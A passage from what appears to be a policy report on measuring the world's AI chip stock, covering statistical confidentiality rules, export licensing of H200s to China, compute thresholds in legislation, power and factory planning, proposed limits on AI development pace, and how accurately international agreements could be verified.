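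Statistical offices test for this with the p-per-cent rule. An office subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and does not publish the total if the remainder is less than *p* per cent of the largest contribution, because the second-largest company could then estimate its rival's figure too closely. Offices choose *p* and usually keep it secret. Here the remainder is 0.1 million, or 2.5% of Google's 4 million, so the total would fail at any ordinary value of *p*.

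The world stock does better under this rule. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about 13.5 million and Google's about 4 million. The remaining 2.7 million is 20% of Nvidia's figure, so an office that set *p* at 10 or 15 could publish the world total. Some offices also refuse to publish a total if the two largest companies account for more than a set share of it. Nvidia and Google accounted for about 87%, so a limit of 85% would block the figure. Whether the publication could exist may therefore depend on which rule the office uses.

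When a figure fails the test, offices have several remedies:

- They combine it with others until the result passes. The five hyperscalers together would pass easily. Without Google and Microsoft, the two largest, roughly 6 million H100e of the group's 14 million would remain, which is more than Google's own 5 million.
- They leave the figure out, and also leave out at least one other in the same table. If an office hid only Google's row, readers could recover it by subtracting the other makers from the world total.
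- They publish a range, or round heavily. For a stock that more than doubles each year, "between 3 and 5 million" is still useful.
- They alter each company's answer by a small random amount before adding up, which protects individual answers and barely changes large totals.
- They ask the company for permission. Nvidia and Amazon have both announced chip counts voluntarily when it suited them.

Delaying publication protects confidential compute figures unusually well. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a company that has kept pace owned only 16% as much compute two years ago as it does now, so a rival gains little from seeing the old figure. An office could ask makers to let it publish their individual figures after two years, which would also let outsiders check earlier estimates.

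The office would have to keep its public estimates separate from its confidential survey answers. It could publish an estimate of Google's compute based on Broadcom's accounts, as Epoch AI does now. But if it adjusted that estimate to match Google's survey answer, it would disclose the answer.

The choice of agency also affects how willing companies are to answer, because a company has more to fear from reporting its chip sales to its regulator than to a statistical office. EIA would conduct its survey under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which allows the answers to be used only for statistical purposes. Commerce conducted its 2024 survey to inform national security decisions, through the bureau that also decides which chips Nvidia may export.

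### Precedents, and who could publish

The closest international precedent is the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), a public database of monthly oil statistics. Oil prices swung sharply in the late 1990s, and governments partly blamed poor data about supply and stocks. In 2001 six organisations, including the IEA, OPEC and the statistical offices of the EU and the United Nations, began sending countries a single short questionnaire. Governments still answer it voluntarily, reporting production, trade, demand and stocks within weeks of the month's end. JODI publishes the results with reliability ratings and corrects them later. Coverage is uneven, especially for stocks.

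An AI compute series could copy JODI's short form, early release and reliability marks, and could also collect data from both makers and owners. If makers reported delivering 5 million H100e in a quarter and owners reported receiving 4 million, the difference would be chips in transit, in warehouses or held by owners who did not report. The rest of JODI is harder to copy because most oil-producing countries already had national figures to send in, while no country has a count of its AI chips.

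Chip companies also run World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which pools their confidential sales figures and publishes totals by type of chip. A separate category for AI chips, counted in units as well as dollars, would fit its existing work. But its members could leave or change the definitions, so the figures would need an outside check.

*Information is Power* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, traces the EIA to an office that Congress established in 1976 in response to restricted energy supplies. It argues that the growth of data centres now calls for similar powers.

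The United States is the best place to start because most of the makers are American companies and most of the chips are there. The Census Bureau already surveys manufacturers under strict confidentiality rules and could add the makers' questionnaire. EIA could ask data centres what they have installed. The European Commission has a legal basis to reuse its totals in European statistics, but the EU had only 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in 2025, according to InfoCom.

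An international body would have to combine the national figures. The IEA already estimates data centres' electricity use every year, and the OECD already counts cloud regions that offer AI chips. Neither can compel companies to answer, and China is not a member of either. Epoch AI has the most experience, and it could keep producing the estimates for makers outside the survey while the official body published the method and revisions.

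## How governments could use the figures

Several government decisions already depend on how much AI compute exists, who can buy it and how fast it grows. These decisions require different figures, some far more accurate than others.

| Decision | Figure needed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| License chip sales to China | US shipments of the same chip model | About 10% |
| Judge whether exports take chips from US buyers | Unsold chips and spare factory capacity | Enough to show what is sold out |
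| Set a training compute threshold | Number of models above it | A factor of two, with yearly review |
| Plan power grids | Power of new AI chips, by region | Enough to expose plans that chip supply can't fill |
| Support new chip factories | Growth in sales of compute | As close as possible, because errors compound |
| Fund public research computing | National stock and rental prices | A factor of 1.5 |
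| Agree limits with another country | Each country's stock or additions | Depends on the kind of limit |

### Export policy

The United States changed its rules on AI chips for Chinese companies twice in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended a presumption against licensing advanced chip exports to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are both within those limits.

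Companies applying for a US license to export AI chips to China or Macau must report how many chips of the same model they have shipped to American customers. The computing power they send to China and Macau can be at most half of what they have shipped to American customers in that model since it went on sale. The licensing decision therefore depends on one company's records for one product. The government couldn't use a confidential statistical survey of chipmakers to check an application, because the answers could be used only for statistical purposes.

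Outsiders can't check the limit well either. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimated that the limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. In November a House committee released licensing data, which Eastland and Ford summarised for Bloomberg in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved nearly 880,000, but the data did not specify the models. If all the approved chips were H200s and Nvidia shipped every one, the total would fall between IFP's two estimates. Checking whether that total exceeded the limit would require an estimate of American H200 purchases accurate to about 12%, but Epoch AI's sales table counts the H200 together with the H100.

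Exporters must also certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The rule gives no method for judging this, so IFP proposed one. For chips already in stock, it asks whether any American customer would buy them at the price offered to the Chinese buyer. For new production, it looks for three conditions:

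- The Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs.
- At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
- Without the Chinese order, the scarce input would have gone into chips for American customers.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers. Sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s. But the median price of renting an H200 had risen over 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, so people still wanted to use them. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the chips at $27,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. Large American customers negotiate private discounts, so only Nvidia and those customers know how $27,000 compares with what they pay. IFP drafted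 questions for the bureau to ask them.

The evidence on new production was much stronger. Makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026, and TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as the newer B200. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so if the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s uses memory that could have gone into 75,000 B200s, which would have had about 1.7 times the total computing power. IFP concluded that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each new H200 exported.

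Nvidia's behaviour supports this. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China early in 2026, then switched the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. But by IFP's ratio, the 250,000 H200s displaced about 190,000 B200s, or 0.43 million H100e, which is only about 2% of the compute sold worldwide in the year to mid-2026.

CNAS doubted that any company could credibly certify that its exports to China did not reduce supply for American buyers, since all AI chips rely on the same factories. Much of the supply meant for China went unused. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China by November, with about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong still awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

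To judge how much chip exports matter to China, governments also need an estimate of China's own production. IFP calculated that a million H200s would give Chinese AI developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. But estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 150,000 to 550,000 H100e, so a million H200s would equal two to seven times that output, depending on the estimate. An American survey wouldn't cover Huawei, so governments would still have to rely on outside estimates for this comparison.

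The year's other change concerned chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule released on 16 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Only 200 GB300s, fewer than three racks, would reach it. The rule adds linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across them.

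National totals could not show whether a data centre had rented 750 chips to the wrong customer, because that takes customer records, which the Commerce Department's new export rule requires data centres to keep. The rule will also produce data that a statistical office could use. It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts companies with American headquarters if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there must disclose their GPU imports and power use. Together, these reports could replace guesswork in Southeast Asia, where customs records of the server trade disagree. Commerce has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and it would need such figures to choose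 those countries fairly.

### Compute thresholds

Some laws apply to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set it at 10²⁶, but the government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, also uses 10²⁶, as did a Utah bill that did not pass the state senate.

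A regulator has to decide where to set a compute threshold and how many staff it needs to oversee the models above it. Two forecasts from 2025 estimate the number of such models.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
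| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then assumes that other models will be spread out below it much as they have been since 2010. Its ranges come from three scenarios. Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the lowest scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the highest.

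Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from a projection of all the compute used for AI. They assigned 40% of it (30% from 2027) to training models for release and divided that among models of different sizes. The two methods agree fairly well. If the number of models grows steadily between Epoch AI's two dates, its figures imply about 118 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

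Both forecasts cover only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or have more than a million users a month. A regulator could have to oversee more models than forecast, because companies that modify a large model may also come under the rules, or fewer, because the rules do not cover models sold only in other countries.

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models above 10²⁶ is for a date only weeks away, but the leading developers now disclose too little for outsiders to count these models reliably. A regulator that receives confidential notices, as the EU does for models above 10²⁵, could publish the total without naming any model.

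An official compute series would also improve the forecasts. Kumar and Manning assumed that AI compute in use would grow 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average, based mostly on Dean's projection of 2.25-fold growth in the chip stock, multiplied by 1.5 for the rising share of chips used for AI. Replacing that projection with the 2.55-fold growth observed up to mid-2026 would raise their growth rate to about 4.4-fold a year.

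The stock figures also show how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes ordinary. At 35% of peak speed, about 19,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That was more than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2023 but 0.06% in mid-2026.

In Epoch AI's central projection, the number of models above 10²⁶ doubles every year, so a forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by one year. A regulator that reviews its threshold annually could tolerate that error. If it never reviewed the threshold, it would need about eight times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2027, or would have to examine each model less closely.

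Alternatively, a regulator could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 would come within a factor of ten of the record. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the regulator would need developers to report the size of the largest run. A model could also fall outside the rules because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though its own risks were unchanged.

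The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the bill's tests as more than $100 million of training compute at US cloud prices and at least $500 million of revenue in the previous year. At $4.00 an hour for an H200, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% of peak speed, down from 8 × 10²⁵ a year earlier, when the price was $3.20. The amount of compute that a fixed dollar threshold buys normally rises over time as computing gets cheaper, but it falls when a shortage raises prices, which would bring more models under the law.

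### Power, factories and research computing

National statistics could give utilities an upper limit on the power that all new data centres together would need, but a utility deciding whether to build a power line for one data centre still needs information about that site. The 19 million H100e that buyers added worldwide in the year to mid-2026, together with the buildings that house them, would draw at most about 18 gigawatts if the chips were all GB200s and 27 if they were all H100s. The United States receives 78% of new compute, so its share would be 14 to 21 gigawatts. If data centres' requests for power in a single year add up to much more than that, many of them are duplicates or will be late.

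Congress is considering who should pay when such plans fail or drive up bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect other customers from the costs of data centres' energy use and transmission lines. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it. Another bill would make data centres disclose their energy and water use.

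Because chip factories take years to build, their planners need to know how fast sales of compute are growing more than how large they are. Sales that grow 2.5-fold a year will be 39 times as large in four years, compared with 16 times at 2-fold growth. A manufacturer that plans for the wrong rate could lose billions, and TSMC's chief executive has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. Reliable quarterly figures on deliveries and unsold chips would help manufacturers tell lasting demand from duplicate orders.

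CNAS warns that if allied governments plan their factory subsidies separately, all of them may pay to relieve the same bottleneck and neglect others. It recommends coordinating the subsidies through Pax Silica, an American initiative on semiconductor supply chains. This would require separate figures for memory, packaging and logic wafers, because a total in H100 equivalents doesn't show which of them is scarce.

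Rough figures are good enough for public research computing. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers access to computing power, and Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal 2026. The largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, 23,000 times as much. At $4.00 an hour, the full $30 million would rent about 860 H200s for the year, or 0.004% of the AI compute in the United States. Even if the estimate of the national stock were wrong by a factor of 1.5, that share would still be below 0.01%.

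CNAS recommends a large increase because the shortage raises prices for researchers as well as companies. The rise in the H200's rental price alone cut what a fixed budget could buy by 20%. A government that set its research budget as a share of national compute would need an official figure for that compute every year. One per cent of the American stock in mid-2026 would have been about 220,000 H100e.

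### Limits on the pace of AI

American legislators have begun to propose limits on how fast AI develops. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of one bill on 19 November, and its sponsors have since released a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on what goes into developing them. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

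Compute is the easiest of those inputs to count. A limit on it would apply to each developer separately, so CAISI would need that developer's own records rather than a world total. Timing is a difficulty because most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about four times as large by then, and a limit set in H100e when the bill passed would be about a quarter as large relative to the stock.

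*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for private work on better models. Auditors inside each company would check the split.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that about half of OpenAI's compute was used for research at the end of 2025. Cutting that share to 5% would be a tenfold reduction. But if total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 5% of it would equal the original amount of research compute in about two and a half years. To keep slowing research by the same amount, the regulator would have to track total compute and keep lowering the percentage. Lifland and colleagues recommend adjusting the minimums according to measured capabilities, which is a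 more direct test, though they concede that companies might learn to game the measurements.

Other proposals don't depend on compute figures. Lifland and colleagues would also consider barring companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait before companies use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A regulator needs dates and access to the company to enforce these rules.

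### Agreements between countries

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, days after the American rule on remote access. China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures against the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). After the meeting, Trump said the two countries had agreed that some joint guardrails on AI were needed, but he gave no details. If later talks turned to compute, negotiators would need to know what the available figures could support.

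In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1.5, typical of Epoch AI's estimates for single chip types, is worth

12 × ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 5.3 months of growth.

An error of 15% to 25% in the world total equals two to three months of growth. An estimate of a single country's stock depends on guesses about smuggling, rented chips and domestic production, and could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 or more.

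| Agreement | Workable with a factor of 1.5? |
|---|---|
| Exchange figures or warn each other of incidents | Yes, since nobody can break a limit |
| Open talks when the stock passes a set level | Yes, with talks perhaps five months early or late |
| Limit yearly growth | Probably, over two years |
| Keep two countries' stocks in a fixed ratio | Only if the ratio is far from the limit |
| Stop adding AI chips | No |

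If two countries agreed to slow the growth of their AI compute from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a country that ignored the agreement would have 1.67 times the agreed amount after one year. If the estimates at the start and end of the year were each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, measured growth would be uncertain by a factor of 1.77, so the violation might not be detectable. After two years, the country would have 2.8 times the agreed amount, and the violation would probably be detectable. If the estimator made the same percentage error every year, for example by assuming prices that were too high, the error would cancel out in the growth figure and one year would be enough.

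When negotiators compare two countries, the independent errors in the two estimates also combine. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its territory as China, but each figure is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, so the true ratio could be between 4 and 13. Negotiators could not tell from these figures whether the two countries were keeping to a limit of five to one.

An agreement to halt growth in compute would be the hardest to check, because the same error in a stock estimate equals more months of growth when growth is slow. If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1.5 equals a full year of growth, compared with five months at a faster rate. Under a halt, any increase would be a violation, but a country could hide a large increase within the margin of error. An error of half the mid-2026 world stock would be about 15 million H100e, as much as ten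 sites the size of Colossus 2. Negotiators would have to rely on inspections of factories and data centres, because a stock estimate could catch only gross violations.

A mandatory survey of chipmakers could reduce the error for American chips to a few per cent, and a 5% error equals less than three weeks of growth in compute at the present rate. The figure for the other party to the agreement would remain less reliable unless the agreement required its chipmakers to report and allowed inspectors to check the reports.

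### Objections

Critics of compute statistics can point out that compute is not the same as capability. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, notes that about every eight months, better software halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model, so developers could make rapid progress even if the stock of chips stopped growing. A little over four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched that model's performance with far less compute than comparable Western models had needed.

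Egan responds that more efficient software also helps whoever has the most chips, and that training the most advanced models still takes ever more compute. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Compute is also much easier to count than algorithms.

These replies work for a statistic but not for a fixed legal limit. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 could be matched a year later by one trained with 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Legislators who use compute as a proxy for risk would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, while the growing number of models would push them to raise it. The objection matters little for grid planning, because software progress doesn't change how much power a chip draws.

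Totals also don't show who holds the chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed offices empty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. At a hearing in December, a senator challenged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on his statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

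A national total would not have revealed either case, since even 100,000 diverted H200s are about 0.3% of the world's stock. Comparing makers' reports with owners' could show that chips are missing, but finding them takes other tools. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. CNAS supports the act and also wants to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to a list of approved chip designers. The list would be short because only a handful of companies need the memory.

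Publishing official figures may help rivals. An official American figure would probably be more accurate than Epoch AI's, and China would receive it without publishing one in return. But the Chinese government can already read Epoch AI's estimates and buy the same satellite images, and learning that the American stock is 22 million H100e rather than 20 million would hardly change its plans. More detailed figures carry a greater risk. A breakdown by site could help someone choose targets for theft or sabotage, and an official estimate of smuggled chips could reveal how much American investigators know. An office could leave out those details and publish the rest.

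Companies and officials would have reasons to influence an official number. Under the January rule, an exporter can send China half as much computing power as it counts as shipped to American customers, so it would gain from a broad definition of "American customer". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the bureau that licenses exports pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that bureau also produced the statistic, readers would have reason to doubt any figure that favoured a sale.

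The usual way to protect the figures is to make a statistical agency that grants no licences responsible for them, and to publish the definitions before the data. Outside estimates also help, because if an official total for Nvidia's chips no longer matched what the company's audited revenue could support, Epoch AI or anyone else with Nvidia's accounts could point out the discrepancy.
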